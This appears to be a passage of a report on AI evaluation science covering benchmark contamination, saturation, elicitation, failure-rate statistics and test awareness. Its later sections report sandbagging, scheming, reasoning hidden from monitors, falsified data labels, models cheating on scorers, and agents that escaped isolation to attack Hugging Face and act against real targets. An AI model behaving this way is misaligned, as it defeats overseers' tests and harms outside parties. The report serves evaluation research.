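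In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in the eight months up to July. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents reviewing the tasks under human supervision found 200 broken ones, and software engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, according to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*.

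A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but even by the lower count of faults, only 531 tasks were sound. The leading model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken ones. It could have done so without memorizing the answers, because some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass. OpenAI's earlier checks had found much less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The second benchmark failed mainly because old software repairs are hard to turn into fair test tasks, even for people who have just seen another benchmark fail for that reason.

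### How fast can a hard test run out?

A benchmark can also stop being useful because models really get better at it. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its hardest level, Tier 4, originally had 50 research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, these can take experts weeks.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). GPT-5 Pro then reached 13%, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports 31% for a later model. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and soon afterwards solved the one problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its launch.

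The first and last scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch AI issued a corrected version in June 2026. According to systems-analysis.ru, the corrected version has 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public, so a score of 97.6% would mean solving 40 of the 41 private ones. Mistakes in the old answer key would have lowered earlier scores, so part of the rise may come from the correction.

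Contamination is a less likely explanation here than for SWE-bench, although OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the opposite for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. With so few problems, the comparison can't rule out a small effect, and it tested an earlier model than Astra. But keeping part of a benchmark secret from everyone is a simple way to check for contamination.

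Saturation causes problems well before a model scores 100%. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks left that could show its upper limit. If a law applied only to models above 24 hours, this result could not have established whether the model was covered.

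Epoch AI has since tried problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open conjectures to prove or disprove, with a budget of $300 per problem. The systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the others solved none. No model could have memorised a solution, and because every model faces the same list, a company can't report its two successes without its 66 failures. For now, though, only two problems separate Astra from the other four systems.

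### A model of how benchmarks wear out

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put contamination and saturation into one mathematical model. They write the score *s* of an AI system as

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

where *q* is the system's true quality, *ξ* is bias, such as the effect of contamination, and *ε* is random noise. *B* is the benchmark's validity. In their model this means how well its questions tell leading systems apart, which is narrower than construct validity. For a system of a given quality, the variance of the score is Var(*ξ*) + σ²/*B*², where σ² is the variance of *ε*.

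Because *B* is squared, halving validity quadruples the noise variance. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points when *B* is 1, so its variance is 9. When *B* falls to 0.5, the standard deviation becomes 6 points and the variance 36. The bias term doesn't change. If its standard deviation across systems is 4 points, its variance is 16, so the total variance rises from 25 to 52 and the typical error grows from 5 points to about 7.

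Each question contributes most to *B* when its difficulty is close to the ability of the leading models. A question that they all answer correctly, or all fail, adds almost nothing. Exposure to developers also reduces a question's contribution. As models improve, the useful part of a fixed benchmark therefore shrinks to its hardest questions, and somebody has to keep writing harder ones. Nathan Lambert observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that developers know much better how to raise scores than how to create meaningful tests at the frontier.

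Esposito and Zhang argue that private firms will invest too little in benchmarks, because everyone can use a good benchmark but whoever pays for it receives only part of the benefit. They also argue that firms gain from influencing which questions go into a benchmark, and gain more when regulators rely on its scores. Together, these predictions make a reasonable case for public funding.

The model is a useful way to organise the problem, but it is not evidence of how fast real benchmarks decay, because Esposito and Zhang did not estimate it from benchmark data. They say it is an open question how much reported progress reflects genuine improvement. Several of their conclusions, including the claim that harder questions become ever more expensive to write, follow directly from their assumptions.

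Their evidence for that claim comes from wages. On a platform run by micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work, people doing the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than people doing the easiest quarter. This suggests that skilled evaluators are scarce. But the data cover training and evaluation tasks in general, not writing benchmark questions, and micro1 has a stake in the conclusion because it sells expert labour.

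The SWE-bench audits also found flaws in more than half of the problems that o3 could not solve reliably. A question may stay unsolved because it is difficult or because it is flawed, and as scores approach the maximum, flawed questions will make up a growing share of those left unsolved. The hardest questions may therefore be a less reliable measure of ability than they seem.

### Should test questions be public or secret?

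Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping current questions secret because, in their model, publishing questions lowers validity. They also recommend making the procedures public, which raises validity in the model. Outsiders would know who runs the benchmark, how it chooses its experts, how it checks for contamination and when it retires old questions.

The first of these results leaves out a benefit of publication: outsiders can find mistakes. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench because it could read the problems and the tests. If they had been secret, a developer whose model's correct solution was marked wrong would have had trouble proving the error. This matters more when a test has legal consequences, since a company facing a fine can reasonably ask to see the question its model got wrong.

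It is also hard to keep a benchmark secret unless the tester can make the developer switch off logging, as the European Commission can. Whoever pays for a benchmark may also get to see it, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath.

| Design | Example | Main advantage | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions | SWE-bench Verified | Anyone can look for faults | Models may have seen the answers |
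| Secret questions | FrontierMath's held-out problems | Developers can't train on them | Outsiders can't check them |
| New questions from users | Arena | Old answers are of little use | Companies can learn what voters like and choose the variant that suits them |
| Unsolved problems | FrontierMath Erdős | Nobody has an answer to leak | Most models may score zero |

The most workable arrangement for a legal test is probably to keep the questions secret, let independent experts inspect them, and publish them once they are no longer in use. If a company appealed, the regulator could show it the disputed questions in confidence and then replace them. Each replacement costs money, but a benchmark whose questions never change will lose its value anyway.

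### Do rankings survive when scores don't?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks are broken but repairable. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" because they have driven progress despite their faults.

The best support for his view comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was long the standard test of image recognition. Researchers had used the same test images so often that they might have tuned their methods to those images. In 2019 Recht and three colleagues collected new images by following the original procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Hardt and Olawale Salaudeen later built ImageNot, a dataset deliberately unlike ImageNet, and trained the main model designs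 on it from scratch. The designs ranked the same way as on ImageNet.

Esposito and Zhang's equation helps to explain how this can happen. If bias adds ten points to every model's score, it cancels out when we compare two models. A buyer can still use the ranking to find the best model, but a regulator with a pass mark of 80% would pass a model that deserves 70%. Inflated scores therefore harm a fixed threshold more than a comparative rule, such as the EU's test of whether a model matches the most advanced ones.

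Language models are a harder case, because their developers choose different training data and some prepare for the tests much more than others. Hardt, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner have shown that such preparation can make one family of models look better than another. They correct for this by giving every model the same practice on relevant tasks before the test. Outside testers would need permission to train the models, and companies rarely give it. The method also suits capability tests better than safety tests. If a tester trained our chatbot to refuse harmful requests before measuring how often it refused them, she would no longer be testing the product that people use.

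## How much does a passed test show about behaviour in use?

Suppose the developer retrains the chatbot from the earlier example, and the new version refuses all 200 harmful requests. The old version's ten harmful answers proved that it could fail. The new result shows only that this test found no failure, because no number of refusals can prove that a harmful answer is impossible.

A success in a capability test is conclusive, but a failure shows little unless the testers tried hard. When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Both questions are also worth asking about an AI test that finds no problems. Thoroughness in a capability test depends mostly on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw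 out a system's full ability.

### Could more effort have drawn out the ability?

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with the best available preparation. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because a model's true limit is unknown, but researchers can measure how much its score changes when they prepare it more thoroughly.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at AISI let models work for longer than usual. While testers usually cap the number of tokens a model can use on a task, McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt and let them submit up to 999 answers. On FrontierMath, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam,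 going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points. The extra tokens added only 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

The FrontierMath figure is rough because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models. The testers were also lenient, giving a model credit if any of its answers was right and, in half of the runs, telling it whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Students don't get such feedback during an exam, but hackers usually do, because they can see at once whether an attack has worked.

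If a model's score was still rising when the tokens ran out, a larger budget might have let it solve tasks it failed. On a set of 71 hacking challenges with a cap of 50 million tokens, all ten models' scores were still rising at the cap. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early and the newer ones generally kept improving, so a budget large enough for last year's models may understate what this year's can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets, which would let a regulator see whether the testers stopped too soon.

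The harness can also hide a model's ability. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and reading files. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap between the best and worst harnesses on the harder tasks was 28 points when runs spoiled by a software defect were left out, and 14 points when they were counted as wrong answers. The simplest harness had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

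Starace had predicted that the choice of harness would matter less for more capable models. This was wrong for Anthropic's models on the harder tasks, where Opus, the most capable of them, gained the most from the more elaborate harnesses. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only about 6 points. A tester therefore can't assume that a strong model will show its full ability in any reasonable set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about "a testing configuration".

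### How many clean trials are enough?

The question about sample size has a mathematical answer if we make two assumptions: the trials are independent, and they come from the conditions of real use. Let *p* be the true failure rate. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gets smaller as *p* gets larger. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

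(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the chatbot's 200 refusals, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5%. With no failures in 1,000 trials, it is 0.3%, so a product that people use a million times a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows at a million uses a day |
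|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These figures are upper bounds. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety guidance uses the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. A regulator who treated the AI figures as predictions could likewise overestimate the true rate.

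A small trial can still support a modest claim. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. That is a good reason to run a larger trial, but it would be reckless to tell patients their hearing was safe.

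The rule also holds only if the tester notices every failure. If her grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If she finds a failure and the developer retrains the model to fix it, she has to start counting again, because her earlier trials were on a different version.

### What happens when use differs from the test?

Adversarial users break both assumptions. An attacker chooses requests deliberately, trying until one works, and then reuses it or posts it online. Suppose a jailbreak turns up in one random request in ten million. A tester would almost certainly miss it in 1,000 trials, or even 100,000, but it could cause thousands of failures in the week after somebody published it.

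Adding a new tool changes the system. If the developer connects the chatbot to users' email accounts, the earlier trials cannot bound how often it will send a message to the wrong person.

Long tasks give a model many chances to fail. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 actions in a test without a mistake, so the bound is 0.3% per action. If mistakes were independent, a task with 200 actions could still include at least one mistake up to 1 − 0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 45% of the time. In practice they are not independent, because an agent that misreads its instructions at the start may act on the misreading for the rest of the task. The tester could avoid this problem by counting each whole task as one trial, but 3 million tasks of an hour each would take about 340 years of running time. Running thousands at once would shorten the wait, but the tester would still have to pay for every task.

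### The rewording experiment

Ordinary users' requests also differ from those in the test, at least in wording. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) examined how much this matters, using 160 harmful requests from AIR-Bench, the refusal benchmark based on government and company policies, ten from each of 16 categories. They produced 20 versions of each request, changing details such as the introductory sentence, punctuation and capitalisation but not the harmful content. Eleven open models gave 35,200 responses in total, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini judged whether each was a refusal.

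For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5% across wordings, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, by as much as 20%. The gap between the best and worst of 20 scores will usually look large because it depends on the two most extreme results. However, when Stanovsky and colleagues compared wordings in pairs, a median of 24% of the pairs differed significantly, compared with about 5% expected by chance. At least some of the variation therefore came from the wording.

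Most of the models were small, and none was among the leading commercial models, which may be more consistent. The experiment also relied on a single automated judge, whose mistakes may explain some of the apparent changes in behaviour. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a score based on one wording is less certain than its error bar suggests. A tester can use several wordings and report the spread of scores.

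Stanovsky and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion, that safety benchmarks don't indicate how a model will behave after release. Their experiment can't establish this, because it didn't measure behaviour after release. A model's average score over 20 wordings might predict that behaviour quite well.

They also argue from theory, comparing benchmarks with crash tests. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, because engineers know which physical factors determine the result. Nobody has a similar theory of language models, so a safe answer to one request doesn't guarantee a safe answer to a slightly different one. They therefore want regulators to concentrate on how people use AI instead of on benchmark scores. The argument is convincing that benchmarks can't guarantee safety, but regulators often accept less than a guarantee. Doctors prescribe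 some drugs without knowing exactly how the drugs work, because trials have shown how often they help and harm patients.

### Can testers forecast failures they haven't seen?

Repeating the same request thousands of times can reveal rare failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this with 313 harmful requests and five open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When they took only each model's most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

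With so many replies, even rare errors by the automated judge can distort the result. If it wrongly labelled one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would produce at least one false alarm. The 17.9% for Olmo suggests that the judge made this error less often with Olmo's replies, but false alarms could still account for part of the 74%.

Drawing 10,000 replies to every request would take a lot of computing, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful replies much more often, and sample from that version. To correct for the difference, they weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. Each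 appearance then counts as 0.001 of a failure. In 500 samples the reply should appear about 50 times, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. A tester who drew 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no failure.

In Angell and colleagues' experiments, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, which most outside testers don't have, though the European Commission can demand it. They also tested only single replies from small models that don't reason before answering, so how well the method works for agents is still unknown.

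Using the same method, they found that ordinary paraphrases could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to a model called Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of 25 paraphrases. A tester who repeated only the original request, even 10,000 times, would probably have concluded that it was safe.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, use a small set of requests to try to predict how likely the worst request in a larger set is to produce a harmful reply. They first estimate this probability for each request in the small set. The highest probability tends to rise as a set grows, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective request. They found that if *q* is the highest probability expected among *n* requests,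 −log *q* is roughly a power of *n*, so every tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *q* by about the same factor.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests succeeds one time in 1,000 and the worst of 1,000 succeeds one time in 100. In base 10, −log *q* has fallen by a third, from 3 to 2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, it will be 1.33 for 10,000 requests and 0.89 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then succeed about 13% of the time. A developer could learn this from 1,000 requests and fix the problem before anyone found the dangerous request.

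When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% of their forecasts of the worst request were that close, and 34% were too low. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. Accuracy within a factor of ten is enough for a warning, but not for deciding whether a company has exceeded a precise legal limit.

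To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of a single harmful sentence or keyword, which is only a rough stand-in for useful instructions. The method also assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same source, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model's replies.

### Comparing predictions with real conversations

Finding out how well a test predicts behaviour in use requires measuring both. The tests that developers publish are often a poor guide to how frequently a model misbehaves, because they are deliberately hard. OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. A model could therefore fail many of these tests and still rarely misbehave with ordinary users.

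Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested an alternative at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the older model's last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the researchers applied the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compared the rates. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

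The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Among kinds of forbidden content that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, it was right about the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's hard prompts. OpenAI had no hard prompts for the other kinds of misbehaviour. Across all 20 kinds, the method was right 84% of the time.

The simulation was less successful at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions before they looked at the real results, although they had updated their software after the model's release. They compared these predictions with a simple forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous release. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but no better on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least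 1.5. Developers most need a forecast for changes like these, but nobody knows beforehand which rates will change.

The worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, their largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. This suggests that better engineering could make the forecasts considerably more accurate, but a regulator would want to see that improvement with the next model.

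Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison consistent, but a grader that can't recognise a subtle kind of deception will miss it in both sets of conversations, and the forecast will still look accurate. The study also left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and use through OpenAI's programming interface, so its results apply mainly to ordinary chats.

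This method, too, can miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%). A forecast based on old conversations also can't include things users will do only once the new model makes them possible.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on real files and networks, and an unreleased model could do real damage. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, giving the imitator access to the original session, the code and records of earlier tool responses. A model tasked with telling real sessions from simulated ones did no better than guessing. When the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to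 those in the real sessions. These results are encouraging, but reproducing the behaviour of the same model is easier than predicting that of a new one.

OpenAI now includes forecasts of this kind in its system cards, and the one for GPT-5.6 covers both ChatGPT and internal use. A published forecast helps accountability by giving a forum something definite to check. If the real rate is ten times higher than the forecast, the forum can ask the company why it released the model based on a bad estimate. But OpenAI holds the conversations and runs the grader, so outsiders depend on it for both the forecast and the real rate.

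Outsiders can make rougher forecasts from public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their experiment with WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from the public data were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more. That is better than chance, but it would be weak evidence against a company that claimed its own data showed the opposite.

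## What if a model behaves differently because it is being tested?

If a model behaves well only when it is being tested, even a thousand trials without a failure are poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. A language model can learn to recognise a test without anybody intending it, unlike the diesel cars that carmakers programmed to detect emissions tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, for example to hide an ability that would lead the developer to restrict the model. A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, so testers have to establish separately whether it recognised the test and whether that changed its behaviour.

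### Noticing a test, reacting to it and interfering with the score

Testers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and counting how often it remarks that it may be in a test. They need the same count for real use, because if a model made this remark in half of all tests and half of all real conversations, its remarks would not show that it could tell them apart. The count also misses cases where a model notices a test but doesn't write that down.

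Testers need an experiment to show that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Suppose the chatbot that refused 190 of 200 harmful requests remarked in 100 cases that it was being tested and refused all of those, but refused only 90 of the other 100. If real requests never look like tests, it would comply with one in ten of them, rather than the one in twenty that its score of 95% suggests. But the requests it recognised as tests may have been the crudest ones, which it would have refused anyway. To find out whether awareness made the difference, the tester has to keep the request the same, change what the model believes about its situation, and see whether the answer changes.

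The same approach can reveal sandbagging. A tester could give a model the same 100 chemistry questions twice, and mention the second time that the developer will remove chemistry knowledge from any model that scores above 60%. If the score falls from 80% to 50%, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A model interferes with the scoring when it passes without doing the task, for instance by finding the expected answer or altering the record of its work. The tester can usually prove this from logs of the model's actions, as long as the model could not edit them, and does not need to know what the model believed.

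### What the 2025 study found

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises a study that the evaluator ran with OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). The researchers put models in artificial situations designed to reveal scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer doesn't want. They also tried a training method that made covert behaviour much rarer without eliminating it. But the models were getting better at recognising the tests, and in one experimental training run their awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

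The study found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from awareness of being tested.

A little algebra puts a limit on how much. Let *f* be the measured rate of misbehaviour, *a* the share of tests that the model recognises, *t* its rate of misbehaviour in those tests, and *u* its rate in the others. Then

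*f* = *at* + (1 − *a*)*u*

In the worst case, the model never misbehaves in a test it recognises, so *t* is zero and *u* = *f*/(1 − *a*). With *a* at 20.6%, *u* is 1.26 times the measured rate, so recognition could hide about a fifth of the misbehaviour. For *u* to be ten times the measured rate, the model would have to recognise many more tests than it mentions recognising.

*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* also reports sandbagging: GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities when keeping them would help it achieve a long-term goal. The goals in a model's instructions strongly affected how deceptive it was, so these results show that sandbagging can happen but don't measure how often it happens in ordinary tests. Apollo Research found evidence of sandbagging in an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 too.

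### Did GPT-6 Astra recognise half of its tests?

Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, claims that Astra could detect that it was being tested "around half the time". She also claims that OpenAI released it although the company's testers had said they could not judge the model's safety. Both claims have serious implications if true.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports the first claim for one group of tests. Apollo put Astra in six simulated environments. In 50.6% of samples at the maximum reasoning effort, Astra's output expressed awareness of being tested. At a lower setting the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was only 9.6% in OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks.

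These rates depend heavily on the conditions. Forkast reports that in an earlier round of testing Apollo found awareness in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5, compared with the 27.7% it found later. "Around half the time" is therefore a fair description of Astra in Apollo's hardest setting, but not of Astra in general.

The second claim is mostly right about Apollo, whose short test produced no substantial evidence either way. Apollo had high-volume access with a visible chain of thought for only two of its three days. But it was testing for deception and sabotage, which are only part of what people mean by "safe". AISI did reach a finding before OpenAI released the model, and it was unfavourable, because Astra had carried out simulated attacks that nobody asked for.

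Apollo had already faced this problem in February 2026, when it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes Apollo's explanation that it had found no egregious misalignment, but that the model often said it was being tested, and that Apollo could not learn much more "without substantial further experiments". Such experiments take time, and developers decide how much time evaluators get.

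Apollo's results are still useful. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 (36%). If Astra had recognised half of its runs as tests and all 17 failures had fallen in the other half, its rate in unrecognised runs would be 0.34%, still about a hundredth of Sol's. Voiced awareness can't explain a difference that large. Similarly, in OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had voiced awareness.

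### Silent and mistaken awareness

Awareness of being tested could explain more of a model's behaviour than its chain of thought shows, because testers who count remarks there miss any awareness the model doesn't voice. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, believes that Astra often recognised tests silently. Nobody has shown how often this happened, but there are reasons to take the possibility seriously. When OpenAI gave models instructions about how to write their reasoning, Astra followed them in 60.9% of medium-length chains of thought, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning was enough to make it write disproportionately less. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* notes that in some successful simulated attacks the model wrote no reasoning at all.

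According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being caught when researchers told it to. This shows an ability rather than a tendency, and OpenAI stresses that such results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. But if Astra ever sandbagged on its own initiative, OpenAI's monitors might not notice.

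Some critics claim more than the evidence supports. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI trained away particular faults without fixing the underlying problem, and that milder flags in the coding simulation were "almost exactly as common" for Astra as for Sol. According to the system card, those flags fell from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra, a drop of 30%. Serious flags fell by more, so a weaker version of the critic's argument still holds.

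Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra sometimes spotted mistakes in AISI's simulation. If it attacks only targets it has identified as fake, AISI's results are much weaker evidence about real attacks.

But models can be wrong about whether they are being tested. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in ten of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison, the attempts were unsuccessful and it is uncertain how far the model recognised its targets as real. AISI also points to incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they acted outside their permitted limits. A model that misbehaves only when it thinks it is in a test can therefore still do real damage.

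### Three scores for one model

METR ran into interference with scoring when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon in June 2026. This is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

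METR considers a model to be cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. Sol sometimes obtained information about a task's hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR then had to decide how to score those attempts.

A model given ten long tasks might solve two honestly, fail three and cheat on five. Its success rate is 20% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 40% (two out of five) if the tester discards the cheated tasks, and 70% if the tester counts cheating as success. Only the last method puts the model's 50% horizon beyond tasks of this length, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three cases.

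| How METR treats cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model might have solved some of these tasks honestly |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Several of the most informative long tasks have no data left |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | It credits work the model didn't do, and lies far outside the range the tasks can measure |

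METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so that estimate rules out very little. The 11.3-hour estimate looks more precise, but its interval doesn't cover the uncertainty about what Sol would have done without cheating. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how much a model cheats, so different instructions might also have changed the scores.

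The imagined law with a 24-hour threshold would cover Sol under two of the scoring rules but not under METR's usual one. METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, not on its own measurement.

### The Hugging Face attack as a failed test

Less than two weeks after METR published these results, agents at OpenAI tried to deceive a scorer on a much larger scale, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack that followed ran an internal research model, and the rest ran Sol.

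The trouble began with a fault in the benchmark. Each task told an agent to break into a program through one particular weakness, but the benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but roughly 1,200 of them found a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, although they recognised that this was outside their task.

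METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to get the answers. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. They were looking for records that might show how this check worked, but OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include it.

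Because the check was missing, an agent that submitted one of the answers would have passed a task that nobody could do as instructed, and OpenAI would have counted this as hacking ability. As a safeguard, testers could include a few tasks that they know to be impossible. A pass on any of these would be evidence of cheating or a broken scorer.

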